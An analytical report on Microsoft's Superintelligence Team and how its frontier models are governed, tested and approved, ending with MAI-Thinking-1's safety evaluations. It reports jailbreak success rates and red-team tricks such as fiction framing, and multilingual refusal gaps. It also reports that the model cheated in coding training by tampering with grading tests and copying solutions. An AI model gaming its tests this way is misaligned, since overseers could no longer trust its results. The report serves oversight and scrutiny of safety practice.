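# The MAI Superintelligence Team and Microsoft's AI safety governance

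## The team and the corporate bodies that oversee it

The MAI Superintelligence Team builds Microsoft's own frontier models, meaning models among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. It belongs to Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that Mustafa Suleyman runs, and dates from 6 November 2025. By then Microsoft had spent years setting up rules and review bodies for AI, including an Office of Responsible AI, a council of executives, an internal rulebook and a policy on dangerous capabilities. Most of these took shape while Microsoft got its strongest models from OpenAI. Now that Microsoft trains such models itself, the review bodies have to check colleagues' work, starting well before a model is ready to deploy.

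### How the team came about and who runs it

Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 along with most of the staff of his startup, Inflection AI. At first he ran consumer products such as the Copilot assistant, and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI limited his other work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the deal had barred Microsoft from its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match a person at most mental tasks, and had capped the computing power the company could use to train a model. Suleyman told them that this was a big limitation for a company of Microsoft's size.

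The two companies replaced those terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said the new agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. One restriction remained: if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, its models had to stay below a computing threshold until OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. Microsoft said this threshold was far above the scale of the leading models at the time. These terms didn't last long either. By April 2026, Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) treated the contract's AGI clause as dead.

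Suleyman announced the team nine days after Microsoft published the October agreement. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay announcing it, sets out the aim in its title, which is very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. Suleyman wanted systems that lean towards particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, with real limits on their autonomy, and he argued that these narrower systems are easier to contain. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how one guarantees the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers. He welcomed "accountability and oversight" but named no body, inside Microsoft or outside, that would provide it. He also didn't mention the Office of Responsible AI, so the essay offers very little evidence of who could stop the team.

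At the start, Suleyman led the team himself. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that other core leaders and researchers from the division would shift their focus to the team. Suleyman also oversaw Copilot until March 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, merged the consumer and commercial Copilot groups under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. GeekWire reported that the change in effect made superintelligence Suleyman's primary mandate, and that he would keep reporting to Nadella.

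Ali Farhadi arrived at about the same time. He is a professor at the University of Washington and a former head of AI and machine learning work at Apple, and until 2026 he ran the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute known for open-source models. By August 2026 he was head of the Superintelligence Team, according to GeekWire's profile of him. The reporting line seems to run from Farhadi to Suleyman to Nadella. The link between Suleyman and Nadella is well supported. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, still described Nadella as chief executive and chairman in October, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, still described Suleyman as head of Microsoft AI in December. The evidence that Farhadi reports to Suleyman is a brief notice of his hiring, AllMind AI's *Microsoft Hires AI2’s Ali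 Farhadi for Superintelligence Push*.

Farhadi and Suleyman describe the work differently. Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. When GeekWire asked Farhadi about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means," and talked instead about cost, reliability and models for particular industries, such as one that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic from the clinic's medical data. By then, the team's products included a coding model, a cybersecurity model and an image generator. The two men's difference in focus matters for oversight because Microsoft has separate procedures for the two kinds of model. The main concern with a hospital model is how people will use it, while the concern with a very capable general model is what it can do in anyone's hands.

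### Who advises, who writes rules and who decides

The **Office of Responsible AI** writes and maintains Microsoft's internal AI rules and reviews high-stakes products before release. In 2025 it also started an Emerging Technologies program, which advises engineers early on capabilities that no formal policy yet covers, such as AI agents that operate a computer on their own. The office's head, Natasha Crampton, is Chief Responsible AI Officer and signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the fullest public account of how the company governs AI.

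Crampton also reviews any change to the company's policy on dangerous capabilities before Microsoft adopts it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision on releasing a frontier model to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. It names none of these people and doesn't formally give Crampton that authority.

The **Responsible AI Council** sits above the office and oversees the whole program. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales and engineering, and it holds oversight meetings each quarter. In a paper for the British government, Microsoft (2023) described the Council as where leaders "confront difficult questions", which suggests that it settles disputes and sets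 direction. Neither document gives it the task of approving individual models, and quarterly meetings would be a slow way to do so. Smith and Scott are obvious candidates for the unnamed executive officers, but that is a guess.

**Microsoft's board of directors** oversees the responsible AI program through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The people who run the program meet regularly with the committee so that directors can see progress and consider AI risks in wider discussions of strategy. The committee's oversight is general, and Microsoft describes no role for it in approving individual models.

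The **AI Red Team**, a group of specialists Microsoft set up in 2018, does hands-on testing by attacking AI systems to find their failures. In the 2023 paper, Microsoft called it independent of the groups that build models and products. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Its independence makes it one of the more important bodies for a team that trains its own models, since the people looking for faults don't have a launch date to meet. The Red Team reports its findings, but somebody else has to decide whether a finding delays a release.

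The lowest level of the structure consists of the **responsible AI champions**, employees inside product groups who advise their colleagues on applying the rules day to day. They work with division-level leaders, who support the vice presidents on the Council. Champions are probably the part of the program that most engineers encounter. Employees who think the process has failed can also report concerns about AI governance anonymously. Microsoft promises them protection from retaliation and updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover AI.

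It is less clear how these bodies connect to the Superintelligence Team. If the Council includes vice presidents from all areas of the business, someone on it should represent Microsoft AI. Farhadi holds the right rank, but Microsoft names only the Council's two co-leads. It is also unclear who, if anyone, leads safety within the team. According to AllMind AI, Microsoft hired Farhadi partly to help shape AI safety, which would make the same person responsible for safety and for delivering models. Suleyman didn't name a safety lead when he announced the team, and Farhadi's August profile doesn't mention one.

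Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reports directly to Nadella rather than through Smith or Scott. If Suleyman and the Council disagreed about a model, Nadella would presumably have to settle it.

### The Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard is the rulebook that applies to the team. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, revised it in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. It then issued separate guidance as new capabilities emerged, for instance on systems that remember earlier conversations. In 2025–26, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the entire standard.

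The new version of the Standard assigns duties according to Microsoft's role and the type of technology. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, and the new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications that Microsoft uses. The Developer Chapter distinguishes between models, platform services (the tools customers use to build their own AI) and finished applications. The Superintelligence Team's products start out as models and often become part of platform services and applications, so several teams can have duties for the same model.

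Core requirements apply to every technology in all three groups. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities or uses need extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only under particular conditions, such as when a model counts as a frontier model, or when a system acts as an agent or holds open-ended personal conversations with users. A small image model might face few requirements beyond the core ones, while a general-purpose reasoning model such as the team's MAI-Thinking-1 could face several sets of scenario requirements.

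This design lets Microsoft change one set of scenario requirements when a new risk or law emerges, without changing the rest of the Standard. It also ties the Standard to the Frontier Governance Framework, which remains a separate document. According to Microsoft, following the Standard's requirements for frontier models leads a team to the same expectations as the framework. In its summary of the rewrite, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that some of the most rigorous measures apply to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. That could matter to a team with a cybersecurity model in its catalogue.

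One of the scenario rules, the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, bears directly on Suleyman's own plans. The first use he listed for humanist superintelligence was an AI companion for everyone that helps people "feel supported". The policy requires developers to use techniques that prevent human-like behaviour in AI systems and to set boundaries that keep users from emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Suleyman's plan is compatible with this, since he also wrote that companions should support human relationships and never replace them. But a companion product would be a fair test of whether a corporate rule can change a product that the head of the division badly wants to build.

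### Sensitive Uses reviews

Some products get a closer look from the Office of Responsible AI, through a program called Sensitive Uses. A review starts when someone can foresee that the use or misuse of a system would do one of three things:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts on an industrial site;
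- restrict or undermine human rights, as with cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

All three criteria concern consequences for people, and none depends on how powerful the model is. Even a modest model would qualify if it ranked patients. Strength alone wouldn't qualify a model, though someone could probably foresee a general-purpose model causing any of the harms on the list. The reviewers seem to read the criteria broadly. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars inside a company's Microsoft 365 account, went to review because of its agentic capabilities.

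The program also extends to Suleyman's division. The Microsoft AI Health Team built Copilot Health, which lets users combine medical records with data from wearable devices, and worked with the Office of Responsible AI on a Sensitive Uses review before the launch in May 2026. The review identified two main risks, answering without a credible medical source and answering before asking the user for enough detail. The team responded by adding a framework for ranking health sources and follow-up questions to the user. This is at least one documented case in which the corporate office reviewed a Microsoft AI product and the product changed in line with the findings, though the account is Microsoft's own and a health application differs from a frontier model.

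The caseload is growing. Microsoft counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases from July 2025 to June 2026, almost a quarter of the just over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. The share of customer-specific systems may well rise if Farhadi's plan for customized models succeeds.

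A broader, lighter process covers generative AI in general. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit the level of risk. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through this process in the same twelve months, or about ten per working day. At that rate, most are unlikely to have received long individual scrutiny, though most were small features that may not have needed it. The totals don't show how many launches reviewers delayed, changed or refused, which would be a better measure of their power.

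### The Deployment Safety Board

When Microsoft's frontier models came from OpenAI, the two companies also reviewed them through a joint Deployment Safety Board. They set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them to. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that any model that reached one needed the board's review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests. The board's review also covered the discovery of the model's capabilities. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product that would contain the model.

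Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 had been through this process. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported, however, that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Indian users of its Bing search engine in 2022, before the joint board had cleared it and against OpenAI's advice. The allegation first surfaced in 2024, and Microsoft denied it to The New York Times but later confirmed it.

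The two accounts can both be true. The board may well have reviewed GPT-4 after people in India had started using it but before its public launch in 2023. However, a pre-release review is much less useful if a product group can test the model on real users first, and OpenAI's reported advice makes it difficult to attribute the test to a misunderstanding. Microsoft also first denied the test, which is some reason to be cautious about its other assurances that a review took place, at least where outsiders can't check them.

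It isn't clear whether the board still exists. Microsoft doesn't mention it in its account of the October 2025 agreement with OpenAI or in the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2026. Even if it does, Microsoft described it in 2023 as part of its work with OpenAI, and the newer framework doesn't require the board to review the Superintelligence Team's models. OpenAI was also involved with GPT-4 and reportedly objected to the Indian test, although Microsoft went ahead anyway. For the team's own models, the Office of Responsible AI, the Council, the Red Team and the executives who approve a release all work for Microsoft.

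## How the Frontier Governance Framework tests a model

The Frontier Governance Framework sets out how Microsoft produces the test results that executives use when deciding whether to approve a frontier model. It covers harm on the scale of national security or public safety, while the Responsible AI Standard covers more ordinary problems such as biased output. Under the February 2026 version, Microsoft tracks five capabilities: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; helping with destructive cyberattacks; doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research; undermining human control; and manipulating people at scale.

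Testing has two stages. The leading indicator assessment uses general benchmarks to find models that need a closer look. The deeper capability assessment then tests for dangerous capabilities and rates them. Suppose the Superintelligence Team trains a general-purpose reasoning model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and wants to sell it in Europe and the United States.

### Which models are in scope

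Microsoft assesses any model that falls under the frontier rules of "applicable laws", rather than setting its own size threshold. The laws it names are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or TFAIA) and New York's RAISE Act. All three use the amount of training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability.

The European threshold is the lowest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission associates 10²³ operations with a model of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large dataset. It can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that a larger one doesn't belong in the category. Microsoft presumably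 means this systemic-risk tier when it refers to the Act's frontier rules, because the basic tier starts at around 10²³ operations and includes image generators such as MAI-Image-1, for which a test of long-context reasoning would be of little use.

California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure and also counts later training of these kinds. The example model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, is therefore in scope only because of Europe's threshold. If Microsoft sold it only in the United States, none of the three thresholds would apply, and on a literal reading the framework wouldn't require the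 leading indicator assessment.

Because Microsoft ties the framework's scope to the laws, lawmakers can change that scope without Microsoft editing the framework. New York did so within weeks of the framework's revision. An earlier State Senate text of New York's law covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the computation also cost more than $100 million. The governor signed an amendment without that condition on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The change made little practical difference because California's law already had no cost condition.

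A change to the EU's threshold would matter more. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the current figure of 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, Microsoft's framework would no longer cover the example model, even though the model would be no safer.

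Microsoft also assesses its own and other companies' models after substantially fine-tuning them, which means using more than a third of the computation that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure for another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations. Both rules follow the Commission's guidelines, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes them. Adapting the example model for a hospital would have to take more than 10²⁵ further operations to count, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. Because the threshold rises with the size of the base model, Microsoft can alter the strongest models most before this rule applies.

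### The leading indicator assessment

Microsoft then tests the example model on benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; long-context reasoning; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. It treats these general abilities as precursors of the dangerous ones.

Microsoft runs the tests during pre-training (the long phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data), after pre-training, after post-training (the phase that shapes the model into a useful assistant) and before deployment. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months, because further fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model stronger. If a model is improving unexpectedly fast, the early tests let the team stop to review it before it has a launch date.

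A benchmark has to meet three conditions. The best models should typically score below 70% on it, since a test they have nearly solved can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. It has to measure an advanced general ability rather than an application such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks or give a score that would send a model on to the deeper capability assessment. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on, but the 2026 text doesn't define the phrase. The 2025 text defined it as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six areas, or results beyond the frontier in most of them. That was an odd rule for a company that was catching up, since a model that only equalled the best rival would have skipped the deeper assessment. Dropping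 the rule may have been an improvement, but Microsoft didn't replace it, so outsiders can't tell what result would send the example model on.

Microsoft argues that general benchmarks are currently the most useful early signal of dangerous capabilities, and that they spare the many models it builds for speed and low cost from further testing. The argument has some merit, since a model that can't plan, use tools or write good software is unlikely to run a sophisticated cyberattack. Microsoft intends to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly as evaluations mature. It had the same intention in 2025.

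The argument is weaker for specialized models. A model trained heavily on biology or software vulnerabilities could be dangerous in its own field and still do poorly in most of the six areas. None of the six is obviously connected to manipulation, either. Microsoft promises a concerted effort to draw out a model's full ability only in the deeper capability assessment, and a model that underperforms on the general benchmarks might never reach that assessment.

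### The deeper capability assessment

If the example model does well enough to go on, evaluators use adversarial tests and systematic measurement to check whether it has any of the tracked capabilities at a high or critical level. They must document their assumptions, methods and results, and state how robust each method is. The last requirement is a good one because Microsoft's own researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system grades another, according to the company's 2026 transparency report.

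The evaluators also have to practise *elicitation*, which means trying to draw out the model's full capabilities. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. A test with a single plain prompt would understate the danger, because attackers would use these techniques too. If the relevant attacker has more resources than the evaluators, Microsoft says the evaluators should extrapolate to what that attacker could achieve.

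Microsoft engages outside evaluators "in ways that are appropriate to the risk profile of the model". Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve them. The evaluators sometimes get access to the model through a programming interface and sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has already run. The second arrangement is much weaker, since the reviewers can't try attacks that Microsoft didn't test. Over the past year Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

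The results lead to a rating of low, medium, high or critical. For advanced autonomy, the scale runs as follows:

- **Low:** the model completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour.
- **Medium:** it completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but a person has to step in when complex errors occur or the operating environment changes.
- **High:** it completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors itself, or it does the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts.
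- **Critical:** it fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which greatly accelerates the field.

This is the most concrete of the scales, but it still leaves a lot to judgement. A model that reliably does a full day's work without help falls between medium and high. Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed, and a model that finishes a three-day task half the time is very different from one that almost always does. The critical level is so demanding that a model might automate nine-tenths of AI research, speed the field up enormously, and still rate only high.

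The scales for weapons and cyberattacks depend on the expertise of the person the model is helping. Giving "some assistance" with a known weapon to someone with a relevant doctorate counts as medium. "Meaningful uplift" counts as high if it helps that expert create a novel threat, or helps someone with a general science education create a known one. For cyberattacks, partly automating phishing for an unskilled attacker counts as medium. The high level includes helping a low-to-medium-skilled attacker by discovering chains of previously unknown software flaws. A model built to find such flaws for defenders would need much the same capability, so the team's cybersecurity work could reach this threshold.

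Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds keep its policy flexible while the science of evaluation is young. A fixed score would tie the policy to one test, and the 70% rule already assumes that tests become less useful over time. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but two honest experts could easily disagree about whether an uplift is "meaningful", and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the lower rating. Publishing the detailed results next to the rating would let outsiders check the judgement without forcing Microsoft to adopt a numerical threshold.

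Evaluators may also consider things outside the model when they rate it, such as safeguards in the surrounding system, conditions in society, and how much the model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. It is sensible to ask what a release would add, but as downloadable models get stronger, the same capability adds less, so a new model could get a lower rating than an equally capable one would have received a year earlier. California and New York are stricter on a related point, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude publicly accessible information, but only if it is available from a source that isn't another general-purpose AI model.

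### From a high rating to a release

A model rated low or medium in every category can be released under Microsoft's normal responsible AI rules. If the example model rates medium for weapons and cyberattacks but high for autonomy, because it codes as well as an expert, that one high rating is enough to trigger further review and stronger protection.

Microsoft must first secure a high-rated model against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. It encrypts the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, limits who can access them, and has specialists simulate attempts to steal them. Microsoft admits that security practice isn't yet good enough for a model rated critical, and expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights.

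Microsoft then applies safety measures to bring the risk down to medium or low, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, telling customers about its limits, monitoring for abuse and releasing it first to trusted users. Evaluators then test the model again. Refusals make sense for weapons and cyberattacks, where dangerous requests are a small part of what people want, but they are poorly suited to autonomy, because customers would buy the example model for its ability to do days of expert coding. Microsoft doesn't explain how it would reduce such a model's risk to medium while keeping it useful enough to sell.

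If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause both development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. This is the framework's strongest commitment because it covers training as well as sales. But Microsoft doesn't specify who declares a pause, how long the team may look for a fix first, or what evidence would end the pause. An executive who wanted to avoid a pause could continue "further mitigation efforts" for a long time without admitting that they had failed.

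If the mitigations work, the unnamed Executive Officers or their delegates receive the ratings from before and after mitigation, together with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make the case for three claims:

1. The model's risk is now low or medium.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.
3. The safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

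The officers must also judge whether the people who wrote the recommendation tried in good faith to find the model's true capabilities. Microsoft doesn't say who writes it, so it could come from the Superintelligence Team itself. Microsoft also doesn't define deployment, so it is unclear whether the team would need approval to use the model heavily inside the company before selling it.

The benefits test is an extra condition, so on paper no amount of benefit can excuse a model that is still rated high-risk. However, Microsoft gives no method for weighing benefits against risks and doesn't say whose benefits count. Customers and shareholders would get most of the benefits of the example model, but the victims of a cyberattack might be neither. Microsoft offers no specific argument for the test, only a general preference for measures proportionate to the risk.

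The framework also gives no reason for keeping the decision in-house. It provides for independent internal audit, in addition to the company's usual board oversight and reporting channels. These checks could expose a bad decision, but outside evaluators have no vote under the framework. The only outside veto comes from the law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

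Microsoft promises to publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and its risk classification. The documentation for customers should summarize the evaluation results, the deeper capability assessment and the mitigations. Where applicable, Microsoft also discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. It may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or could help attackers. It sets no deadline for publication. If testing ends at the leading indicator assessment, the model gets no risk classification, so there might be little to publish about it.

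### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The two versions share most of their wording, including the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, which Microsoft left as they were. The main differences are these:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in pre-training | The thresholds in applicable laws |
| Trigger based on expectations | Any model optimized for, or expected to have, frontier capabilities | None |
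| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | Performance beyond the existing frontier | None, though the term remains |
| Fine-tuned models | No specific rule | Fine-tuning with more than a third of the base model's computation |
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Leading indicator assessment | Three points in development | Four, with a new one after post-training |
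| Repeat of the deeper capability assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk profile |
| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Internal experts independent of the developers decide |
| Automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning | An example of monitoring in use | No mention |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
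| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

The new rules are stricter in some ways. The example model would have been too small for the 2025 size trigger, which also ignored post-training, where developers of reasoning models can spend a lot of computation. But in 2025 Microsoft also had to assess a small model if the company expected it to have frontier capabilities. Now an unusually efficient model below 10²⁵ operations can go without the leading indicator assessment, even if its developers know that it is exceptional, unless the Commission designates it.

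Less frequent framework reviews and repeat assessments make the framework less strict, at least on paper. Microsoft attributes the change in reviews to regulation, and California and New York do set once a year as the minimum. It attributes the change in repeat assessments to emerging industry standards. Models still go through the general benchmarks every six months, and the results could send them back for closer testing, which partly offsets the less frequent assessments. Microsoft's change log doesn't mention the deleted definition or the deleted example of monitoring, unless "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency" covers them.

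Loss of control and harmful manipulation are the most prominent additions. Evaluators are supposed to rate a model on every tracked capability using the published thresholds, but Microsoft gives none for these two. It is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. If the example model learned to deceive its developers, no rating would require anyone to act, although Microsoft's promise to pause is broad enough to apply.

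In its transparency report, Microsoft states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and describes them as greater openness about existing practice. But in the same report, it lists the update on loss of control among the ways it deepened its readiness for new risks. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft no longer promising to repeat assessments on a six-month schedule. If practice stayed the same, either no model had yet needed a repeat assessment, Microsoft wasn't following the schedule it had published, or it still follows the schedule but no longer promises to.

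## What is public about the checks on the team's models

MAI-Thinking-1 is the Superintelligence Team's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Microsoft offered it to selected customers in a private preview on 2 June 2026, then opened a public preview and put the model on the EU market on 12 August. Most of what outsiders know about its safety testing comes from Microsoft AI's 109-page technical paper, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Microsoft AI designed and ran most of the tests itself.

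### How training rewarded safety

Microsoft AI defines safety as giving helpful answers that comply with company policy, so a model can fail either by helping with a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should answer. Its launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), treats both as defects and argues that a model which refuses legitimate requests "under the guise of safety" isn't serving people. The safety training therefore mixed harmful prompts with borderline ones, which touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer.

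The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. It trained one specialist model for maths and science, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged the three and ran a final, lighter round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals.

AI judges scored each answer to a safety prompt on whether it broke policy, engaged with the request to the right degree, and had a suitable tone. A separate reward model, trained on human ratings, scored general quality. Microsoft AI found that it couldn't simply average these scores, because an unsafe answer could still score well if people liked how it was written. In an audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke policy got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. The team therefore gave any answer that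 broke policy the lowest possible score. This is a sensible design, but it depends heavily on the judge, because if the judge misses a violation, training rewards the unsafe answer for being well written.

Microsoft AI also used safety tests to decide which versions of the model could move towards release. Each candidate had to reach a minimum score on a fixed set of tests and do no worse than the last accepted release. To set the minimum, Microsoft AI compared the training recipes it had tried in that cycle and looked for the point where more safety began to cause too many refusals or too great a loss of quality. The minimum therefore depends on what the recipes can achieve, not on how much harm is acceptable. The second requirement limits any decline in safety scores, but a more capable model that fails equally often can do more damage with each failure.

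### What the safety tests found

The main internal test covered eight categories of harm, including weapons, self-harm and cyber harm. For each category, AI judges measured how often the model responded safely to highly sensitive prompts and how often it helped with harmless ones. Microsoft AI reported a better balance between the two than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight categories, with the largest gains on weapons, self-harm and elections. The test gave extra weight to prompts that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This helps find weaknesses, but the scores don't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

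A second test used about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering a harmful request. Some simply wrapped the request in a disguise, others combined several disguises or switched languages, and the adaptive ones changed tactics in response to the model. The share of attacks that worked was as follows:

| Model | Simple disguises | Combined disguises | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
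| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 is about as robust as its rivals here, though more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks still worked. The comparison may understate its relative robustness, because the rivals' figures include the effect of filters that their makers run around the models.

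Human testers looked for problems that automated tests miss. In fifteen rounds during development, Microsoft AI's own red team, which included outside annotators, ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios of five to ten turns each. Some tricks kept working, such as presenting a request as fiction, claiming a professional credential, or asking the model to expand an answer it had hedged. Microsoft AI used the findings in further training and reported that attack success in the priority categories fell by about 22% overall, by 44% for jailbreaks and by 30% for child safety. These are relative reductions reported without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often attacks still succeeded. The testers worked mainly in English and didn't test the model while it was using tools, although Microsoft sells it partly as a coding agent.

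Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately and found faults, including a weakness to an automated attack that keeps refining its prompt until the model complies. The model also answered requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused in English. The Superintelligence Team trained the model on new examples of both problems. It reported a large improvement on the first and said it had closed "a significant portion" of the language gap, again without figures. Still, this is good evidence that people outside the team tested the model and that the team changed it as a result.

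### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In the paper's passage on independent red teaming, Microsoft AI says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Microsoft may have run such tests elsewhere in the company, but the paper reports none, and it gives no rating on the Frontier Governance Framework's scale from low to critical.

The weapons results in the main safety test don't fill this gap, because they measure whether the model is willing to help, while the framework is concerned with how much it could help if it tried. A model that knows a lot about pathogens can score very well by refusing, and the jailbreak results suggest that a persistent attacker would often get past the refusals. On cybersecurity, MAI-Thinking-1 matched Sonnet 4.6 on one public test and beat it by 63 to 56 on another, but both check whether a model writes insecure code for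 a programmer. They provide little information about how useful it would be to someone attacking a network.

The omission also seems at odds with Microsoft's voluntary commitments of July 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised that independent outside experts would red-team any new and highly capable foundation model it trained, and that this would "include testing of dangerous capabilities". Outside vendors did test MAI-Thinking-1, but apparently not for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could reply that a medium-sized model isn't "highly capable" in the sense it meant.

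The most relevant evidence on loss of control comes from the coding training, where the model sometimes cheated. It searched the internet for published solutions, looked through a project's saved history for the fix, or tampered with the tests that graded its work. Microsoft AI caught this with an AI monitor and human reviewers, then restricted internet access, removed later changes from the project histories and restored altered test files before grading. Microsoft AI admits that some forms of tampering are hard to prevent. The paper doesn't report how often the model cheated, or whether the finished model still cheats when it has the chance.

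### Was the model big enough for the framework to apply?

The lowest computing threshold that brings a model under the framework is Europe's, at 10²⁵ training operations. Microsoft AI published the inputs for estimating MAI-Thinking-1's training operations, but not the total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a short piece of text. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, but the estimate counts only the 34.7 billion that are active for any one token.

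| Stage | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training, first phase | 3.4 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training, second phase | 0.15 trillion | 0.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Total before reinforcement learning | 33.55 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

The hardware figures support this estimate. Pre-training ran on 8,192 chips at about 20% of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Microsoft AI lost 51 hours, or 10% of the run, to failures and slowdowns, which implies about 459 productive hours. Multiplying these figures gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, a little above the rule-of-thumb estimate, which leaves out some of the computation. By either method, the model was still roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ operations below the European threshold when mid-training ended.

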